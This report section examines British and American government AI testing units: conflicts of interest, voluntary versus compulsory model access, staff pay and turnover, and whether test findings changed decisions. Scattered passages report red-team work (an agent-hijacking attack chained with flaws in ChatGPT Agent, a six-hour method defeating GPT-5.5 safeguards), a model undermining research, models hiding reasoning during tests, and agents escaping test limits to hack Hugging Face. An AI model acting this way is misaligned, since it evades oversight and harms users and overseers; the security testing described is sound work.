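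### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

The best-documented recent conflict-of-interest dispute concerns ARIA, a research funding agency that does not evaluate models for the government. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had been the prime minister's AI adviser and sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan that this "creates a clear conflict of interest". Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), describes the Anthropic post as a global lobbying role. She asked for answers by 18 September on what assessment the government had made before it agreed, and what would prevent any transfer of commercially valuable information from ARIA to Anthropic, "intentional or otherwise".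 She did not accuse Clifford of misusing anything.

She also asked whether a conflict of interest could be too serious to handle by recusal, which means stepping out of the decisions the conflict affects. Clifford could leave the room when ARIA's board discussed a grant to one of Anthropic's competitors. But much of ARIA's research involves AI, and a chair also helps set the agency's direction, which affects many grants.

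Recusal would work even less well at a testing unit. Almost all of AISI's work concerns a few developers, so a chair with a job at one of them would have to be recused from most decisions. ARIA has a founding statute, which AISI lacks, but that did not prevent the dispute. A law that protects a body from abolition does not restrict its leaders' outside jobs unless it includes rules on them.

### Would a legal power improve the tests?

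Voluntary access has failed several times, for different reasons. Google was late in sharing Gemini 2.5 Pro, though no government had asked it to wait, and a legal duty to share models before release could have prevented the delay. In September 2026 the White House was the obstacle, so a British legal duty would have helped much less.

The argument against compulsion is that a law can require a developer to hand over a model, but it is harder to require other help, such as an engineer's suggestions about where the safeguards are weakest. Anthropic said in September 2025 that deep access and regular conversations had helped government testers find more complicated weaknesses, and OpenAI gave a similar account. These accounts are good evidence that informal help improves tests, but much weaker evidence that a law would end that help. Both companies also have an interest in keeping their cooperation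 voluntary.

Bank supervision suggests that legal powers to demand information need not end voluntary cooperation. Supervisors can demand almost any document, but much of their work still happens in ordinary conversation, partly because banks expect gentler treatment if they volunteer a problem than if they hide it. Some AI companies may also be helpful now because they hope to make a law unnecessary. If so, ruling out legislation might make them less helpful.

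Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access and do more research on emerging problems, such as how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done. That would make AISI harder for AI companies to punish. But nobody in the British government would then know what the next frontier model could do before criminals had it, and that knowledge is the main thing AISI offers ministers.

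Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand access to models that AISI sees by agreement, so researchers have a chance to compare compulsory and voluntary access. If both bodies tested the same model, researchers could compare which versions each received, how long each had, which questions the developer answered and how many serious weaknesses each found. If the AI Office received complete files but found half as many weaknesses as AISI, the informal help developers give AISI would be worth protecting. If the two did equally well, the main argument against compulsion would be much weaker.

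AISI could start collecting its side of that evidence now. For each frontier release, it could publish the date it received the model, the versions it requested and received, and whether the developer asked for changes to the report. Companies might object to disclosing those requests for changes, but a list of dates reveals no trade secrets. After a few releases, the record would show whether developers gave AISI worse access after it criticised them.

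## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

Government testing units compete for staff with the AI companies whose models they study, and those companies pay several times as much. To attract people, governments have relaxed their recruitment rules, offered fixed-term jobs instead of long-term careers, and relied on the appeal of the work.

### What the two sides pay

The closest comparison is in London. The AI Security Institute's advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, sought people to study whether AI models hide their reasoning or behave differently during tests. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* sought people for similar experiments, such as training a model to get round the company's own safety measures. In the United States, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* invited applications in December 2025 from scientists who could design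 and run evaluations at CAISI. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes a job training and testing AI agents.

| Employer | Place | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | London | £85,000–£95,000 |
| Anthropic | London | £260,000–£370,000 |
| CAISI | Washington or San Francisco | $120,579–$195,200 |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | $380,000–$500,000, plus shares |

Anthropic's lowest salary is nearly three times the maximum AISI expected to pay, though outstanding AISI candidates might get up to £115,000. OpenAI's lowest salary is almost twice CAISI's highest.

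These figures are only a rough guide. Anthropic's own website listed a narrower range for the London job, £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares. AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% of basic salary, worth about £13,000 a year at this level, narrows the gap slightly. Shares in a fast-growing AI company could widen it a great deal.

The pay gap is larger for senior staff. AISI pays at most £145,000, while Anthropic offered between $350,000 and $850,000 for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* to build autonomous AI systems and defences against them.

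AISI's pay has also stood still. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher*, an older advert, offered total pay of £65,000 to £145,000, and its more recent *Expression of Interest* offered the same. At the top level, basic pay rose by £5,835 between the two, and the allowance on top of it fell by the same amount. Staff gained a slightly larger pension, while inflation reduced what their salaries could buy.

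### How governments compete

That allowance is the main way AISI raises pay above normal civil service rates. It makes up about half the salary at the level where AISI expected to hire most of the researchers in the June advert. NIST has its own broad pay bands, and it advertised the CAISI job in the top two. But the 2025 limit on most federal salaries was $195,200, so CAISI could not offer more than that, even in San Francisco.

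Governments can also hire faster. British law normally requires the civil service to fill posts through fair and open competition, but AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI approached the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, about this problem in 2024.

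AISI and the Commission tried out "class approvals", which now let AISI fill certain kinds of post without an open competition and without asking the Commission about each person. In return, AISI must give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it appoints. The Commission began with a small number of posts, then allowed more, and has since extended the scheme to other organisations.

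Jobs filled under the exemption are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments over about six months, all for 24 months. Pay Band 2 is the level of a director in the senior civil service, but appointments can qualify for the list by salary as well as rank, so it includes research and software engineers. It also includes AISI's heads of testing and alignment and its chief information security officer.

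Unless AISI extends these appointments, they will all end in or around 2027. Losing 15 senior people in one year would hurt a technical staff of little more than 100. The number of terms ending then is probably higher than 15, because the list omits lower-paid staff and anyone whose name the Commission withheld.

Another route is secondment, in which a person works for the government temporarily but remains another organisation's employee. The same list shows law firms lending lawyers to Britain's competition regulator for five to eight months. None of AISI's 15 appointments was a secondment. Universities can lend testers without much difficulty, but a tester on loan from OpenAI would still be an OpenAI employee. CAISI has also looked outside the normal federal system, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits.

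Finally, governments can offer work that people can't easily do elsewhere. In its adverts, AISI promises access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power and freedom from "product pressure". In the June advert, it also mentions access to written reasoning from several developers' models. A researcher at Anthropic can study Anthropic's models in more depth but would rarely be able to compare them with competitors' unreleased ones. This attraction depends on the companies continuing to share their models, so an interruption like the one in September 2026 could also make recruitment harder.

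Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower pay. Their source is not independent, because it is the Commission's article about its own scheme and quotes AISI's technology chief praising that scheme. The fact that AISI has recruited from the leading AI companies is better evidence.

AISI can also recruit more widely than its American counterpart, CAISI. It considers applicants of any nationality, though some may not get the security clearance they need. CAISI accepts only US citizens, which rules out many of the researchers at American AI companies.

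### Headcount and departures

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its advert for one of its two top jobs. It does not publish figures on how many people leave, and the known departures are from senior posts. An AISI profile named five leaders, and by November 2026 the interim director, chief technology officer and chief scientist had all left those posts. That is a lot of change in a small group, but the interim director's post was temporary, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stayed on as vice-chair. These changes are also weak evidence about turnover among the engineers who run the tests.

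CAISI has not published a headcount. ABC News called it "tiny" and reported that it had lost staff, without saying how many. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, its $10 million budget would pay for at most about 40 people, with nothing left for computing. IFP, an American think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which would pay for about 20 more. IFP estimated that even a minimal version of the centre needed $26 million a year, and a properly equipped one $84 million.

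The centre was not replacing the people who left. In March 2026, NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster. By 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, in fields ranging from hacking to biology, and none was hiring. The page gives no reason. The plan to move three senior officials to the White House would leave the already small centre with fewer experienced staff. Transformer argues that a law establishing the centre might help it attract staff by making it more stable. This is plausible, but the centre would also need to open vacancies.

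### The 2025 cuts at NIST

In February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and that the dismissals would gut the US AI Safety Institute. Fortune (2025) cited reports of up to 500 dismissals among NIST's roughly 3,400 staff and called the institute "effectively done for".

Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and the government can dismiss them more easily than established staff. New units are therefore unusually vulnerable to cuts. The institute was barely a year old, so dismissing probationary employees could have removed most of its team, where an older laboratory would have lost a few junior people. The institute survived under a new name and continued testing, but the number of staff who left is not public.

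The effect on the rest of NIST is clearer. By early 2026 the agency had lost more than 700 positions through resignations and other voluntary departures, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the face recognition tests, lost about 89 people in a year, almost a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left.

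The laboratory's cybersecurity division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and soon lost more than a fifth of them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Outside observers expected this to hurt its work on encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The work slowed but continued, and by early 2026 NIST had tested its first product of this kind. Its backlog of encryption checks had also fallen to about six months, from nearly two years in 2020. David Hawes, who manages the checks, said this progress came "in spite of the loss" and that the backlog would be much shorter if those people had stayed.

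Hawes's team checks products against a published standard, so a new employee can read the standard to learn what counts as a pass. Frontier testing has no such standard, so losing a quarter of the staff would probably do more damage to a frontier testing team.

### Term appointments at 18F and the US Digital Service

The US government had used fixed terms to attract technologists for a decade before the 2025 cuts. After the disastrous launch of the health insurance website HealthCare.gov, President Obama created the US Digital Service in August 2014 to send small teams of engineers into federal departments. Like 18F, it hired most of its staff for two-year terms, renewable once, for a maximum of four years.

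Fixed terms attracted engineers who would never have accepted a career in government, but they also guaranteed turnover. If nobody may stay longer than four years, a team of constant size loses at least a quarter of its staff each year on average, and more if some people leave early. Anyone who joined 18F on such a term in 2014 had to leave or find another kind of appointment by 2018, even if they knew their agency's systems well.

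Some of them left the unit and took that knowledge to other parts of government. Charles Worthington, an experienced engineer and early member of the Digital Service, became chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2017, while a Digital Service team was helping to rebuild the department's website.

The losses of 2025 were more abrupt. In January President Trump turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign. The government dismissed about 40 of the original staff in mid-February, and 21 more resigned together 11 days later. One of those dismissed, Jonathan Kamens, had led security for the veterans' website and warned that its users' health and financial data would be at greater risk with nobody in that job. Kamens had an obvious grievance, but even a short handover would have reduced the risk. 18F's staff also got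 no handover when it closed two weeks after the dismissals.

The Trump administration has since returned to fixed terms. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists to work in government for two years each.

### What turnover does to a team

Suppose a testing unit has 100 technical staff and loses a quarter of them each year, regardless of how long they have been there. After one year 75 of the original team remain, after two years 56, and after three years 42. The unit has to hire 25 people a year to stay the same size. If it loses half its staff each year, about 12 of the original 100 remain after three years, and it has to hire 50 people a year.

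Much of the effect of staff turnover doesn't show up in headcount, because both units still have 100 people. But at any annual count, 25 people in the first unit have been there for less than a year, compared with 50 in the second. If newcomers do half as much work as experienced staff in their first six months, the first unit loses the work of about six full-time testers a year and the second about 12. Experienced staff also have to interview and train the newcomers.

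Two-year terms that nobody renews cause even more turnover. If the start dates are spread evenly, half the staff leave each year and none of the original team remains after two. If everyone starts at the same time, the whole team leaves at once. AISI's 2025 appointments, made within about six months of each other, carry some of that risk.

Under a hiring freeze, a centre with 40 people that loses a quarter of its staff each year would have 30 after one year and about 17 after three.

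### What stays and what leaves

When technical staff leave, the knowledge they have written into code is the easiest to keep. A test written in Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, consists of a set of tasks, the instructions and tools a model uses to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect also logs each step of a run. A new employee can run a predecessor's test on a new model, compare the scores and read what the model did.

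Making Inspect free has also helped AISI recruit, because people can learn it before they apply. In the June advert, AISI asks research scientists for experience with tools like Inspect. Outside users could also maintain Inspect if everyone who built it left AISI.

The American centre, CAISI, has also stored a good deal of its work in tools, guidance and agreements. To test whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions, it built an imitation of Google's office software and used AI models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It has published evaluation code for these tests and draft guidance on running automated evaluations that others can reproduce. It also has agreements with three frontier developers that let it attack their models without breaking the terms of service. The agreements are with the centre, so they remain in force when the person who negotiated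 them leaves.

Judgement is much harder to preserve. When a model fails a hacking task, an experienced tester may notice that it had the skill but was using a broken tool, while a newcomer may record the failure and conclude that the model is safe. Experienced staff also know which engineer at an AI developer will answer an awkward question, and they remember failed ideas, which people seldom write up.

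Written records can leave out details that matter. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons programme needed more of a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process but at first got poor results. They then found that the original material had depended on an impurity, which their cleaner ingredients lacked. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even careful notes might not have mentioned it.

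AI testers will rarely need a method that old, so for them the greater loss would be the people who can design new tests.

### Is high turnover a failure?

Short stays have advantages in this field. Someone who left an AI company three years ago has not helped train current models, so regularly hiring newcomers keeps a unit up to date. People who return to industry may take with them a better understanding of governments' concerns, though the prospect of returning can create a conflict of interest. AISI seems to have planned for such stays, since its older job advert asked applicants to commit to at least 24 months.

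But newcomers need someone to learn from. The best arrangement is probably for researchers to come and go while a permanent core looks after the test systems, the security of the work, and relations with developers and intelligence agencies. AISI's 24-month terms for its heads of testing and information security are therefore more worrying than those for its research engineers.

AISI could show which kind of turnover it has by publishing each year how many technical staff left, how long they had stayed, where they went and how long their posts were empty. If most people completed their two years and AISI replaced them within about three months, the turnover would be as intended. If many left in their first year, or the same posts were repeatedly empty for six months, AISI would have a retention problem. The number of candidates who turned down an offer because of pay would help show whether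 raising salaries would solve it.

The effect of staff leaving also depends on where they go. A tester who moves to the National Cyber Security Centre still works for the government, and one who joins a university may come back. If nearly everyone went to AI companies and nobody returned, the government would be paying to train those companies' staff.

CAISSI would have to start with more basic figures, namely how many posts it has and how many of them are filled.

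Either unit could also test its stored knowledge by giving new staff the code and notes from a year-old evaluation of an open-weight model, whose files do not change, and asking them to repeat it without contacting the original evaluators. If they got a very different result, they could call their predecessors to find out what the notes had left out.

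## Whether findings change decisions

A testing unit could keep its best staff and still make no difference if nobody acted on its findings. Those findings could lead a developer to fix a flaw, a minister to change policy, a government purchaser to turn a product down, or a legislature to write a rule.

Proving that a lab's test influenced an AI company or a minister requires evidence that they would have acted differently without it. That is hard to establish because companies test their own models and ministers take advice from many people.

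| Decision | Evidence that someone acted on a finding | Evidence that the test made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A developer fixes a flaw | A dated report of the flaw, a matching change and a repeat test | The company's own testers had missed it |
| A minister acts | Official advice that relied on the finding before the decision | An earlier draft of the policy without the measure |
| A purchaser rejects a product | A purchasing file that gives the test result as the reason | The product would otherwise have won |
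| A legislature writes a rule | Drafting papers or debates that rely on the finding | The rule was not already in the bill |

An effect is documented if there is good evidence that a finding led to a particular change. It is plausible if the finding came first and fits the decision, but other causes could explain it equally well. If a decision-maker only mentions a unit's work, that counts as citation. By this standard, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1983 report on lie detectors had a plausible effect on the law Congress passed five years later.

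### What five innovation labs changed

Innovation labs often struggled to turn findings into decisions. McGann, Wells and Blomkamp studied five labs in Australia and New Zealand for *Innovation labs and co-production in public problem solving* (2019). Three belonged to governments, and the other two, a non-profit and a commercial design agency, depended heavily on government work. The researchers interviewed 35 people in mid-2018, and one researcher spent several days at each lab.

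Much of the labs' work ended with what staff called "insights". Staff interviewed people who used a service, worked out what was going wrong and gave the department a report. Few projects changed a policy, and most prototypes existed only on paper. One lab director said it would be "a stretch" to claim that the lab was affecting the policy system.

The changes that did follow were mostly practical. One lab helped build an online tool that showed in real time which women's refuges had space. A ministry held design sessions with 13 welfare recipients, and its changes to local offices included new seating and wall colours. McGann and colleagues compared this kind of influence to letting residents choose the colour of park benches. The refuge tool was more useful than that, but it did not change the government's policy on family violence.

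Lab staff blamed middle managers, whom some called "permafrost", and the constant movement of officials between jobs, which meant a project could lose the official who supported it before it finished. Ministers wanted something they could announce quickly.

Only seven of the interviews were with officials from organisations that had worked with the labs or hired them. Lab staff have little reason to understate their own influence, so their admission that they changed few policies is credible. Their explanation is less credible, because a manager who ignored a report might have given a different one, such as that the report contained nothing new.

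### Which tested changes cities kept

Cities have dropped changes even after testing them in randomised trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office ran with 30 US cities between 2015 and 2019.

In one trial, a city wanted more people to pay overdue traffic fines. It randomly assigned people to receive either its usual letter or a simplified one, then compared how many in each group paid within three months. Across all 73 trials, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from 15%.

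Conditions were good for adoption because the changes were cheap, the evidence came from the city's own residents, and the department had helped design the trial. Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking each department whether it had kept the new version. They had records of every trial, so their follow-up was not limited to the successes.

The cities had adopted the tested change in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%.

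| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The change appeared to make things worse | 25% |
| It appeared to help, but the result was not statistically significant | 25% |
| It helped, and the result was statistically significant | 30% |
| The city already sent a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |
| The message was new | 12% (6 of 52) |

Academics and staff of behavioural units had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between existing and new messages, but the actual gap was 55 points.

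DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. If a city already sends a monthly reminder, an official only has to change the wording, but someone has to take responsibility for sending a new one. After most trials of new messages, nobody did. Printing costs can't explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages. Differences between well-run and badly run cities can't explain it either, because it also appeared within the same city. But the researchers did not choose at random which messages were new, so part of the gap may reflect something they could not measure, such as how much a department cared about the problem.

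The finding that evidence hardly affected adoption is less certain. Cities adopted 38% of the third of changes with the largest effects and 17% of the third with the smallest. Each third had about 24 trials, so these were roughly nine adoptions and four. The difference could be due to chance, but the study is too small to rule out that cities preferred changes that worked well.

Because of inertia, the cities achieved an average gain of only 0.89 percentage points, compared with the 2.70 they would have achieved by adopting every effective change. Staff turnover may also have mattered, since cities adopted 33% of changes when their contact for the trial still worked there and 19% when that person had left. City employees said it would help most if leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful remedies.

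AI developers already have staff who repair safeguards, so reporting a new flaw to them is like suggesting better wording for an existing letter. A finding that calls for a new law or a cancelled release is more like proposing a new letter, because acting on it is nobody's routine job. If AI testing follows the same pattern, testing units will get many flaws repaired but rarely change a larger decision. But a dangerous model matters far more than a reminder letter, so an alarming enough result might persuade a minister to act without any established procedure.

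### Flaws that developers fixed

The clearest American case involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in it. CAISI's testers had early access and later attacked the released product. At first they thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent.

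The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

The findings had a documented effect here. The flaws were specific, OpenAI fixed them immediately, and its own testing had apparently missed them. Someone else might have found them later, but users would have been exposed in the meantime. OpenAI has an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, but it had little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product.

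AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was longer and is harder to assess. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August. AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them in response, and the two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. According to OpenAI, some led to product changes, some to changes in how it enforced its rules, and some to further training of the filters that detect dangerous requests. One group of flaws let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering the moderation system.

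CEPA, an American foreign policy think tank, says in *Britain sets AI safety standards* that the flaws would have allowed users to develop biological weapons and that OpenAI fixed all of them before GPT-5's release. OpenAI's account doesn't establish either claim. In it, OpenAI doesn't give a date for each repair or say that every report led to one. OpenAI also notes that AISI had help that a real attacker would lack. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

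There is therefore documentation that AISI affected the safeguards, but not that OpenAI repaired everything in time. How much AISI added is also uncertain, because OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours and might have found some of the same flaws. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find attacks that worked across the whole system, but developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

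The AI Security Institute was partly judging the results of its own work. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does not give the number of repairs.

Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports AISI's view that safeguards appear to be getting better across companies. AISI may have contributed to this trend, but companies have their own reasons to prevent misuse, including the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. The trend therefore shows only that an effect from AISI is plausible.

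### Releases that went ahead

In its tests of GPT-5.5, AISI took six hours to develop a method that defeated the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. Both The Decoder and Digital Watch report that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI released the model with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date".

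OpenAI responded to the warning, and its safeguard updates are probably a documented effect of it. It is unknown whether the updates worked. Even if the new safeguards were OpenAI's strongest, they could still have failed against AISI's method. OpenAI may have tested this itself, but it went ahead even though AISI had been unable to confirm the fix.

An earlier case is the 2024 test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the first joint tests by the British and American institutes. They tested the model before its release and published their report in November, about four weeks after it went on sale. The American testers had tried publicly known methods of getting round the model's safeguards, which worked most of the time. The institutes did not recommend a delay, and the model was much less capable than those of 2026, so Anthropic did not clearly disregard a warning.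 But the report describes no change that resulted from the finding.

Anthropic's decision to release Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is better documented. AISI's finding that the model tended to continue undermining research appeared in Anthropic's own report on the day of release. The test gave the public more information, but there is no sign that it affected the release. Three months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a prior test by AISI, so it evidently does not require such a test before release.

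None of these cases shows that a government finding stopped or delayed a release. That fits the pattern in American cities, since postponing a launch, unlike repairing a filter, is not routine. It also fits AISI's lack of power to halt a release. However, a company that postponed a launch by a week to fix a flaw would have little reason to announce it, so public evidence probably understates the effect of findings on release timing.

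### Tests of Chinese models

The two governments have also jointly tested models that neither could expect to change, such as Kimi K3 in July 2026. Repairing an open-weight model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. The findings could still help a government decide how urgently to strengthen its defences, or a company decide whether to use the model.

The AI Security Institute's summary reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models, but it doesn't name any decision that this finding changed. The test could still be useful, because a government that learns a foreign model is less dangerous than it feared may be right to do nothing. But choosing to do nothing leaves even less evidence than taking action would.

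CAISI's reports on Chinese models may have had more influence on businesses. Senator Budd said the reports on DeepSeek steered American companies away from unsafe models. That is plausible, but many companies already had reasons to avoid DeepSeek, such as concern about sending data to China. Documenting the effect would require an example of a company that planned to use a DeepSeek model but chose a different one after reading CAISI's report.

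### Ministers' statements in September and October 2026

In a written statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, Narayan cited AISI's finding on how quickly models' hacking ability was growing. The statement also lists many government measures, including £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents. This alone is not enough to conclude that AISI's finding led to the measures.

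AISI published the finding in May 2026, too late to have prompted some of the government's cybersecurity measures. The government had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 and announced its £210 million plan for protecting public services from cyberattacks in January 2026.

Incidents over the summer, in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended, could also explain the newer measures. Much of the statement is about these incidents. Three days before the statement, Chi Onwurah had written from the House of Commons to ask Narayan for the government's view of one incident, in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. These events explain the programme for responding to incidents at least as well as AISI's measurements do.

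The hacking finding has therefore only been cited, although AISI may have more influence on what happens next. Narayan said ministers would consider changing the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of guidelines for judging an organisation's cyber defences, and that AISI would supply evidence. Officials would revise a document that organisations already use, much as the cities revised existing letters.

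On 12 October, the government went a little further and said it would consider how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through changes to the cyber bill (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). AISI plausibly contributed to this idea, since it had disclosed an incident of its own in August. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents, and the announcement does not name any AISI test as the cause.

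A rule was only under consideration. Narayan told developers that day, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but this was advice they were free to reject.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The most prominent example of AISI's influence on a prime minister is the four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent Andy Burnham on 29 November. The next day, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees.

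In Byrne's transcript, AISI's directors say that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They say it was highly uncertain how far this process would go. In another passage, they warn that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, and again stress their uncertainty.

Burnham proposed the four international guardrails at the same hearing. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham as chair. It said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

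There is better evidence of influence here than in the September statement, because Burnham named AISI as a source of the decision. Burnham told MPs that the intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute", but also from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. There were several other possible causes:

- Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter.
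- Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda.
- Byrne's committee had published many of the same principles about two weeks earlier.
- The Department for Work and Pensions had recently suffered a cyberattack that Burnham thought AI tools had probably made possible.
- The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

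The letter probably put into writing what AISI had already told Burnham, and then made it public. Burnham mentioned taking considerable advice beforehand, and the Prime Minister's Office refers to conversations with AISI in the preceding days. A prime minister is also unlikely to receive a letter on Sunday and design a Cabinet committee and an international proposal by Monday afternoon, so the letter was probably not the main cause of either.

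AISI's advice therefore plausibly led to the new policy, but it is less clear that its tests did. The passages that Burnham read concern how companies build their models, which AISI could have learned by talking to the companies. AISI's scientists may still have mattered because they could judge whether the companies' warnings were credible.

Government papers could resolve much of the uncertainty about what led to the decision. If a draft from early November contained the four guardrails and the Cabinet committee, the letter mainly helped Burnham present a decision already made. If those ideas first appeared after a briefing from AISI, and officials cited the briefing as the reason, there would be documentary evidence that it influenced the decision.

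### Government purchasing

CAISI's March 2026 agreement with GSA supports USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try AI systems and get help buying them, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). CAISI will also help make tools for measuring how well a system works once an agency is using it.

CAISI's tests could become an effective way to influence agency purchases, because agencies already have to compare products before they buy and could add a test score to that comparison. But the announcement names no product that an agency accepted or rejected because of a CAISI test. So far, GSA has only recognised CAISI's expertise and, as far as is publicly known, has not based a purchase on it.

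An agency could document that a test changed a purchase by setting a minimum score before it knew which companies would bid. If the cheapest otherwise acceptable product then failed the test and the agency bought another, the purchasing file would show both the decision and what the agency would have bought without the test. The file would also need evidence ruling out other reasons for the choice. The administration's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, for example, was about military uses of its models, not a test score.

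### Records that would show influence

AISI and the developer could keep separate dated lists of the flaws they find in a model and compare them after its release. If AISI found 12 serious flaws and the developer's own testers had independently found nine of them, AISI would have added three. The developer could still repair each flaw as soon as anyone reported it, as long as its testers did not see AISI's reports while they were working. AISI would then need to test the repairs, which it could not do with GPT-5.5.

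The interruption in AISI's access in September 2026 allows a rougher comparison. If AISI has since tested Mythos 5.1, it could report how many serious flaws it found that Anthropic, METR and Anthropic's contractors had missed. Results from one model would not prove much, but several such flaws would suggest that AISI's earlier testing had been valuable.

The US National Transportation Safety Board shows how a government body without regulatory powers can track its influence. The board investigates accidents and publishes recommendations. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department, and the board then records whether it considers the response acceptable.

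AISI could do the same with its recommendations to ministers and developers, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Each entry might give only the model, the kind of risk, the date of the recommendation, the reply and the result of any repeat test. The list would show refusals as well as successes. It would not prove that every accepted recommendation changed a decision, since a minister can accept advice to do something already planned. For the most important cases, Parliament could ask for the drafts from before and after AISI gave its advice.
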